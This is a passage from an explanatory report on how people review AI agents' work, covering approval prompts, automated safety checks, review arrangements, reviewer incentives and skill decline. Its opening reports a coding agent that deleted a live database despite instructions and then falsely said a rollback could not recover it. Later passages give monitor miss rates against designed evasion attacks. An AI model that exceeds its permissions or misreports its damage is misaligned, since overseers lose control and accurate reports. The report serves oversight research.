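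An agent can also give a false account of damage it has done. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted the app's live database although he had told it to make no changes without permission. It then told him that rolling the database back to an earlier version would not recover the data, but he tried the rollback and it did.

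In all these cases, people needed information from outside the agent's report to learn the truth. Lemkin found out by testing the database. Nesta's analysts read the code and knew about the change in the data. The person ordering a pizza could have looked in the basket.

### Comparing the remedies

Agents could ask for approval less often, saving prompts for actions that nobody can undo. Wu and colleagues recommend letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some entirely. Magentic-UI already limits approval to consequential steps such as payments. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught more than three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts, which supports asking less often. But even early on, they missed about five in six, so prompts must also become easier to judge. A good prompt would show what the action will change,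 such as "this deletes 4,000 customer records and there is no backup". Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study also wanted to propose an alternative, because sometimes neither "accept" nor "reject" was right.

Making actions reversible reduces the need for prompts because mistakes do less harm, although reversal can't help once an agent has leaked a password. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, 19% of the answers mentioned ways to limit or undo damage, while 35% mentioned seeing what the agent does and why.

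Automated checks suit dangers that someone can describe beforehand. Fatigue doesn't affect them, and in Anthropic's experiment the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant prompts, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for independent confirmation. He doubts that any such check could stop an agent from installing a harmful package if the instructions made it look like a normal step in running tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

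In Anthropic's outside testing, the check also missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed to get past it. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A check that blocks too many actions would bring back the interruptions. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing people down, but the figure doesn't measure how many blocked actions were harmful.

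This kind of check also looks for destructive or unauthorised actions, not mistakes in the work. It isn't designed to stop an agent from saving Nesta's faulty dataset or paying a duplicate invoice that it had permission to pay. Catching those errors requires a task-specific check, such as a search for repeated payments.

Linking results to evidence helps people catch errors that no rule anticipates, because they can compare a claim with its source. The third Magentic-UI study suggests that links make this checking faster but not necessarily more accurate. Links should help more if they lead to records that the agent did not write. A green tick copied from the agent's log gives the person no new information, but a link to the live basket would have shown two items where the log listed three. The interface could also compare the log with the basket automatically and show the person only the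 mismatch.

None of these remedies would easily have caught the change in Nesta's data, because no source document contradicted the agent and none of its actions looked dangerous. Once someone had explained the new definition, the agent handled it correctly every time. In that case, a person could intervene most effectively before the work began, and doing so required an analyst who already knew the data.

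## Which review arrangements produce better work?

A reviewer can make an agent's work worse, for example by correcting four errors but overruling five correct results. An employer needs to know whether the reviewed work is better than the agent's work alone, and whether the improvement is worth the reviewer's time.

### When a person and an AI beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The table gives the differences in performance, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

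| Person and AI together, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
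| The better of the two, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on which of them was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI scored alone.

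Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, a company may lower the quality of the work if it brings in an agent because it outperforms the staff and then asks the same staff to approve each result. A clerk who can check the result against the purchase order is probably better placed to catch errors, like the bird-watchers.

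The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, a person and an AI together were usually less accurate than the stronger of the two alone. Combinations did better in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, but only 34 of the 370 results came from these tasks, and the gain over the stronger partner could be due to chance. The evidence that the two types of task differ is stronger than the evidence for that gain. Creation tasks may be easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, both did the whole job and the person then picked an answer. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

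Explanations and confidence ratings from the AI made no significant difference to the results. This is discouraging for designers who want agents to prompt users to check their output, although the average covers many experiments and combines useful explanations with useless ones.

All of these experiments predate current workplace agents. Most of what an agent produces would count as creation, but approving or rejecting the finished product is a decision, so the discouraging results for decision tasks may apply to the review. Most experiments also scored overall accuracy, which counts every error equally. A reviewer who stopped one ruinous payment but wrongly rejected ten good invoices would therefore be scored as having made the work worse.

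### Judging separately and comparing answers

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In independent-first review, by contrast, the person and the AI judge the same case separately before their answers are compared. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a version in which a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree.

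Suppose a person answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent, so neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60% | 15% |
| Person wrong | 20% | 5% |

They agree on 65% of the cases, and their shared answer stands. They disagree on the other 35%. If the second person is right on 75% of those, the overall accuracy is:

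60% + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 86%

This arrangement does better than either the person or the AI alone. Its remaining weakness is the 5% of cases in which both are wrong, because nobody checks again when the two agree.

Berger and colleagues found that when an AI advised people whose own answer was wrong, and the AI's was right, they switched only 34% of the time. When the person was right and the AI wrong, the person kept the right answer 80% of the time. At these rates, people advised by the AI would be right in 60% + (0.34 × 20%) + (0.80 × 15%), or about 79%, of cases, slightly less often than the AI alone. They changed their answers much less readily than the analysts in Anthropic's trial, who switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. The difference may be because the analysts' agent argued for its position.

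To test the method on real judgements, Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten existing datasets with about 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers took answers people had given without AI, paired them in every possible way, and calculated what each pair and the AI would have decided. Independent review was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI advice came with explanations, independent review was better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker did little better than chance.

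The weakest third of reviewers gained the most, 8 points, compared with 1.9 for the strongest third. Results also depended heavily on the tie-breaker's skill. The weakest reviewers did 17 points better than with AI advice when the tie-breaker was strong, but average reviewers did about 3 points worse than with AI advice when the tie-breaker was weak. A company would therefore do well to reserve its best people for the disputed cases, which made up 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

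### When people and AI make the same mistakes

The 86% figure depends on errors being independent, but real errors overlap because some cases, such as blurred photographs, are hard for everyone. In the reanalysis, tie-breakers were right in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. On the cases the AI got wrong, independent review was about 12 percentage points less accurate than AI advice. Independent review was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

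With tie-breakers like these, accuracy in the example falls to 60% + (0.71 × 20%) + (0.47 × 15%), or about 81%. Suppose the first person's errors also overlap with the AI's, so that both are wrong in 12% of cases instead of 5%. They are then both right in 67% and disagree in only 21%, with the AI right in 13% and the person in 8%. The accuracy becomes:

67% + (0.71 × 13%) + (0.47 × 8%) ≈ 80%

The company has now paid one person to judge every case and a second person to decide a fifth of them, but its results are no better than the AI's alone.

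The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AI advice because it compares two people with one. A second person might also have helped the advised reviewers. Nobody in the ten datasets worked this way, and a tie-breaker who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed may think harder than someone unaware of the disagreement, or may try to guess which answer came from the AI.

*Judge first, then ask*, an online training module, describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which 150 participants worked with a simulated AI and made their own judgement either before or after seeing its advice. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely as the others to be right when the AI was wrong, but they did worse when it was right. If an employer's agent is very accurate, having staff judge first could therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

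Independent review suits invoices in that a clerk's decision to pay or hold is easy to compare with the agent's. But the clerk would have to match all 212 invoices unaided, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Independent review is even harder to apply to code, since two very different programs can both be correct. For such work, a person could more easily commit to part of the answer before seeing the agent's, such as a rough estimate of a total or a list of cases the program must handle.

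### Who answers for the work

A reviewer's incentives can matter as much as the order of the answers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model of workers who choose rationally whether to check an AI's output. Checking takes the worker's effort, while much of the harm from mistakes falls on the employer, so a worker can reasonably check less than the employer would like. In the model, a tiny difference in ability can also produce a large difference in behaviour.

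The earlier calculation of when a question is worth asking shows how both could happen. With its original figures, checking saves time only for someone who catches more than two-thirds of errors, so a clerk who catches 68% should check everything, while one who catches 65% should check nothing. Suppose a colleague does half the work of fixing each error, so that an error takes up 30 minutes of the clerk's time instead of 60. Even a perfect check would then save the clerk an average of 1.5 minutes but take two minutes, so a clerk who considers only their own time would never check.

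Making reviewers answerable for errors can improve their work, since people examine information more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgement. Some companies may be weakening this effect by describing agents as colleagues. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), 23% of 1,261 managers in finance and human resources reported that their organisation lists AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. Wiles and colleagues imagine an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to approve, reject or hold each invoice.

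In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Finance managers checked budget reports, and the others checked job descriptions. Managers read one of three introductions to the same documents. A third read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, a third that "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, had drafted them, and a third that Alex, a human employee, had drafted them.

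The label did not significantly affect how well the 813 managers in the final sample reviewed overall, but it did have an effect among those whose organisations already listed agents on their organisation charts.

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 37% | −7 points |
| Combined review score (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
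| Asked for a second review | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

F1 combines the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors, and both shares fell. This looks more like careless reading than leniency, because more lenient managers would have flagged only the most obvious errors, and more of their flags should have been right. Managers who thought a human employee had written the drafts showed no comparable decline.

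The requests for a second review were reasonable. Managers earned a bonus for requesting one if they had caught less than half of the errors and paid a penalty if they had caught most of them, and the typical manager had caught well under half. A second reviewer could make up for a careless first one, if the company employs one who reads the document. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Dunham (2026) quotes Wiles's less generous description of these managers as "kicking it down the road".

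The finding rests on a small part of the sample, probably about 60 managers for each label. Companies also choose whether to put agents on their organization charts, and those that did were larger and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and managers' own use of AI, and none of these reproduced the pattern. However, the introductions also described the tool as something the manager had "recently started using" and ALEX-3 as six months into the job. Some managers may have relaxed because ALEX-3 seemed to have a track record.

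Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes, which would restore the incentive to check its work. But an owner without the time or authority to check would only take the blame, as Elish warns.

### More code and slower review

Short experiments can't show whether a company ends up producing more good work. Software companies' records provide better evidence because developers usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before merging it into the shared code.

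Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied records from Jellyfish, a company that measures the work of engineering teams. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, they found that AI raised the amount of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%, but produced no statistically significant rise in completed software. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. Reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request, and the share of employees doing reviews rose by 14%.

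These figures suggest that the extra code is waiting for reviewers, but they are weaker evidence of how well reviewers are checking it. A pull request that takes ten days may spend nine of them in a queue, and more comments could mean closer scrutiny or worse code. Counting completed work is more useful than counting lines because nobody benefits from an unfinished feature, but a finished feature can still contain serious mistakes.

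The evidence on quality is mixed. TechRadar reports that AI-generated code needed substantially more corrections. Jellyfish, describing an early version of the study that covered 500 companies, says quality doesn't seem to suffer. In separate data, Jellyfish found that companies that use AI heavily devote a larger share of their pull requests to fixing bugs. It says AI may be causing more bugs or helping teams fix more of them.

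A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found a similar gap between code and finished products among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The most autonomous coding agents raised commits, or saved code changes, by 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. App marketplaces gained some new apps, but total app use did not rise.

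Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic formula that gives the two equal weight, this elasticity implies:

output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this example, human and AI effort both start at 1. If AI effort doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The example assumes equal weights for human and AI effort, but it shows why a company that buys faster agents without adding reviewers may gain little.

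### Twice the pull requests, with less human review

A company can avoid a review queue by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

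| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Each developer's output roughly doubled, although not all of the increase was due to AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that using AI increased a developer's pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, either of which could be due to chance, but the researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer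 each month between July 2025 and April 2026.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. They coped mostly by approving more without comment. These approvals roughly doubled, while the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. If the shares and the total are measured from the same starting point, about nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review as before.

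Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These figures are reassuring, but both can miss a decline in quality. A merge shows that a change passed review, which is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient. A revert happens only if someone notices that a change did harm and decides to remove it. If a new payment program occasionally pays an invoice twice, nobody will revert it until someone finds the duplicates, and fewer people are now reading the code. Developers may also repair a bad change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests in the same analysis, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They had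 no data on outages or on how easy the code will be to maintain.

The steady revert rate is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that AI review is as good as the human review it replaced. The company may have had more human review than it needed, or the harm may take longer to appear than the ten months after the target.

Pull request counts are an even weaker measure of useful work. When Jellyfish turned on an AI reviewer for 18 of its engineers, their pull requests more than doubled. Jellyfish said the engineers had changed how they shipped code and had not written more of it.

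### Four ways to use a reviewer's time

None of these field studies randomly assigned teams to different ways of reviewing, so a comparison has to combine indirect evidence with arithmetic. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer takes two minutes to check each output and recognises 80% of the wrong ones they check.

| Arrangement | Outputs opened | Errors among them | Errors caught | Reviewer's time |
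|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 33 hours |
| Random sample | 200 | 10 | 8 | 6.7 hours |
| Riskiest first | 200 | 30 | 24 | 6.7 hours |
| A second AI flags outputs for the reviewer | 100 | 35 | 28 | 3.3 hours |

The comparison depends on the numbers of errors in the last two rows, which are based on assumptions about how good the risk ranking and the second AI are.

Reviewing everything catches the most errors if the reviewer stays alert for all 33 hours, but the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that few people would. A reviewer who comes to recognise only half the errors catches 25, about as many as one who checks only the 200 riskiest outputs and stays alert throughout. Complete review makes most sense for small batches, or where a single error could be disastrous.

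Random sampling catches few errors, but it is the only one of the three cheaper arrangements that shows how common errors are across the whole batch. Finding 8 in 200 outputs suggests about 40 in 1,000, the same number that a full review finds. Sampling can also reveal a type of error that nobody expected. A clerk who opens 60 of the 208 invoices that the agent passed has a 64% chance of opening at least one of the three duplicates. If the clerk recognises it, they can search the whole batch for repeated payments and find the others in minutes. However, a sample with no errors is only limited evidence that the batch has none. If eight of the 208 invoices were wrong, a random 60 would still miss all eight about 6% of the time.

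In risk-based review, reviewers concentrate on the outputs where an error is most likely or would do the most harm. The software engineer Addy Osmani similarly argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that a solo developer with no users and a team maintaining a ten-year-old application need different kinds of code review. Good signals of risk are hard to find. Two candidates are the agent's own doubts and disagreement between the agent and an independent judge. In the worked example where the AI's and the judge's errors were independent, the two disagreed on 35% of cases, which included three-quarters of the AI's errors. When their errors overlapped more, they disagreed on 21% of cases, which included only two-fifths of the AI's errors.

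A reviewer's behaviour can also suggest that they have missed errors. *Judge first, then ask* describes a 2026 experiment in which 77 people worked with an assistant that made planted errors. Those who missed the errors pasted the assistant's text five or six times a minute, often in whole paragraphs, while those who caught them pasted one to three times a minute and often edited the result. An employer could ask for a second review of work assembled by rapid pasting, although this has the same drawbacks as other monitoring of staff.

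A second AI can check everything without getting tired. Anthropic's test of an automated check is good evidence that this can catch dangerous commands, but the evidence that it finds ordinary mistakes is much weaker. A study by He and colleagues measured how many pull requests received an AI review, but not how many errors the reviews found, and Jellyfish's test with 18 engineers measured output. The second AI may also miss the same errors as the first. If only 15 of the 50 errors were among the 100 items it flagged, the reviewer would catch 12.

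A company can combine these arrangements. Suppose the second AI flags 100 outputs containing 35 errors and passes 900 containing 15. The reviewer opens all the flagged outputs and a random 40 of those it passed. The 40 extra checks take 80 minutes and give the reviewer about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the 15 errors in any batch, or 93% over five similar batches. Each error found this way is an example of what the second AI fails to flag.

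## Do people stay able to check an agent they use every day?

The comparison of review arrangements assumed that a reviewer recognises 80% of the errors they look at. After a year of working with an agent, the same person may recognise fewer.

Attention can fall as the agent proves reliable, so that a clerk who still knows how to spot a duplicate invoice stops looking for one. Skill can also fade through disuse, as Bainbridge warned about operators who only monitor a machine. A clerk may then look carefully but no longer notice what is wrong. A clerk who joined after the agent arrived may never have learned to match invoices. A bonus for catching errors might help the clerk who has stopped looking, but clerks who have lost the skill or never learned it need practice or training.

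Researchers also need different evidence for each problem. To study attention, they must vary how reliable an AI is, or seems, and record how carefully people check it. To study fading skill, they must test experienced people without the AI before and after a period of using it, and compare them with similar people who never had it. To study beginners, they must randomly assign learners to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it.

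### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the best-known experiment on attention, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at maths for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answer for each one. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

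He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one of three AI tools, and told those with a tool roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications and received feedback. The results below cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
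|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about one and a half times as long on each application as those with the 85% tool. But those with the 85% tool spent about as long as people with no AI, so the experiment mainly shows that the weaker tool made people work harder.

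Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort, so people check only if the AI is wrong often enough. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 point and a wrong one 0, and checking subtracts 0.2 but always reveals the right answer. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking is worth 0.8 and accepting its answer is worth 0.75, so the recruiter checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85% of the time, accepting is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and gets 15% of decisions wrong. The recruiter makes a sensible choice in both cases but makes more mistakes with the more accurate AI.

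Real recruiters could not check that well, since they were right only 72% of the time without AI. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that people whose tool was right 85% of the time would have done much better by accepting every recommendation. They lost accuracy by overruling good advice, which is a different failure from not paying attention.

The evidence that the weaker tool led to better decisions is also thin. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker tool scored about 0.2 points higher (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Oddly, recruiters agreed with the 75% tool only 53% of the time. If they had ignored it completely, and their errors were unrelated to its errors, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time.

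Collins adds that the descriptions of the tools differed in praise as well as in the percentage. The company was described as "very pleased" with the results of one tool and "pleased" with those of the other, so recruiters may have responded to the praise. He doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. If the praise did matter, a vendor's confident description of an agent could lead people to check its work less from the start.

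The experiment is best treated as an early result, because *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later paper on AI and teamwork, still cites it as a 2022 working paper. The experiment also lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether attention falls over months. The data on long-term Claude Code users cover a longer period, but they don't show whether those users have become less attentive.

### Learning a new tool with AI

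The evidence on beginners is stronger because it includes a randomised trial. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone could search the web, and everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

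Engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The point totals in the paper imply a slightly smaller gap, of about 15 percentage points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Reviewers of an agent's code need this skill more than they need to remember how to write code. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the engineers without AI learned to debug from their own mistakes. The typical engineer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and fixing some of them required understanding how Trio works. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned to compare question types.

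These engineers were new to Trio but not to programming, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. The result therefore also applies to experienced people doing unfamiliar work. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too much on AI particularly when a task is slightly outside their field, as when a developer uses an agent to write in a language they haven't used before.

### Six ways of using the assistant

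Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the engineers in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| What the engineer did | Engineers | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then let the AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 |
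| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The last three groups scored at least about as well as engineers without AI. An agent's default behaviour makes some of these habits easier than others. A directive agent that returns finished code makes it easy to hand over everything. An agent that explains its choices, or asks the engineer to predict what the code will do, brings the engineer closer to the habits in the lower half of the table. Claude Code's learning mode and ChatGPT's study mode already offer something similar, but this trial did not test them.

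People who repeatedly asked the assistant whether their code was right scored lowest. An agent that invites users to check its work could encourage the same habit if it offers to do the check itself. Extra work helped only when it involved thought. Engineers who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

However, the researchers randomised access to the assistant and let the engineers decide how to use it. Engineers who ask about concepts may be more curious, more able or less rushed, and might have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the highest-scoring one has only two people. Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns do not show cause and effect. To test for that, researchers would have to randomly assign engineers to an assistant that only writes code or to one that also explains it and asks questions.

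The quiz also came straight after the task, and the engineers, who were paid a flat fee, had no further need for Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less of the person, but nobody in the trial used an agent.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found more mixed results. It tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly, unless they were linked to the teams for two major programming competitions. Among users who started in the AI era and reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards AI-like practice went with better results when AI was not available. The researchers suggest that the competitions select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. But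 they inferred AI use from patterns in the records, and people may turn to AI because they are struggling to improve.

### Doctors who work without AI again

The most cited evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

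Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI detection system. Across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before the system was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats this drop as a signal that needs further testing because it comes from a single before-and-after study.

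The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall in detection rates. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if AI caused the fall, detection rates alone can't show whether the doctors lost skill or kept it and became less watchful without the marks on the screen.

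A longer study did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

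| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the study was too small to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the fall in Poland.

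This study had no comparison group either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

AI may even help some beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but these trainees might have learned when the engineers did not because the AI left more of the task to them. A mark on the screen shows a trainee what a growth looks like, but the trainee still has to move the camera, look and decide, whereas the coding assistant could do the whole task.

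Most workplace agents resemble the coding assistant in this respect. A clerk whose agent matches every invoice gets much less practice than a doctor whose AI marks the screen, so the Norwegian result is weak evidence that the clerk will stay able to check the agent's work.

### Why experts recover from errors but still follow the agent

People who know their subject get more out of agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that particular task. An accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert if they specified the right reconciliation rules and caught a case the program handled wrongly.

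Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still reached verified success. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so people may not need deep mastery to supervise an agent reasonably well.

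These comparisons account for the type and value of the work, but the ratings of expertise and success are not independent. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and one sign of success was that the user said the result worked. A session that goes well can therefore make its user look more expert.

Expertise can help people recover from errors without protecting them from influence, because the two involve different situations. This may be why the findings seem to conflict with the trial in which Anthropic's analysts followed their agent whatever their experience. They also seem to conflict with a trial Sánchez describes, in which wrong AI advice misled doctors trained in how AI works.

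In the Claude Code data, "trouble" meant something visible, such as an error message, a failed test or a frustrated user. An expert who knows something is wrong is better placed to work out what it is. The analysts had no such signal, because both options were defensible and nothing failed. If an analyst had used the agent's preferred weighting in Claude Code and the tests had passed, Anthropic would probably have counted the session as a verified success.

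Benk and Miller's word puzzle results support the same conclusion. Knowledge improved people's sensitivity but did not affect how much evidence they required. An expert may therefore be good at telling sound work from faulty work and still accept too much faulty work.

Experts also have more to check. Each of their instructions led Claude to take about 12 actions and write 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. At 240 words a minute, an expert would need about 13 minutes to read the output from one instruction.

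### What a decisive study would measure

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the question remains open. Experiments can test what people learn, but only on a small scale, while companies' records of millions of sessions don't show what people can do unaided. Anthropic's session data, for example, record how often people succeed with Claude, but not whether the same people could find a fault without it.

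Researchers could settle the question by running the trial proposed earlier for at least a year, with both experienced staff and new recruits. That trial compares a directive agent, an agent that invites checking, and no agent. Every few months, the researchers would count the planted errors each person caught and give everyone, including the group with no agent, a set of faulty work to check without AI. Together, the two tests could separate the three causes.

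| Cause | Errors caught in the agent's work | Errors caught in the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention has fallen | Fewer than before | As many as before |
| Skill has faded | Fewer than before | Fewer than before |
| Skill never developed | Few from the start | Few, while recruits without an agent improve |

The researchers could also offer a bonus for each planted error caught. If people's detection rates quickly recovered, they had probably stopped looking. If the bonus made no difference, they had probably lost the skill or never had it.

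The study would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, which is somewhat smaller than the gap among the engineers. If a quarter of the participants left during the year, each group would have to start with about 85. Experienced staff and new recruits would each need three groups of this size, for a total of about 510 people.

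Keeping one group away from AI for a year would be difficult. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though each session was short. It would be easier to enforce a delay, where an employer gives the agent to some teams a year later than others. The tests without AI would also have to be short and infrequent, because each one gives people practice in the skill whose decline the researchers want to measure.
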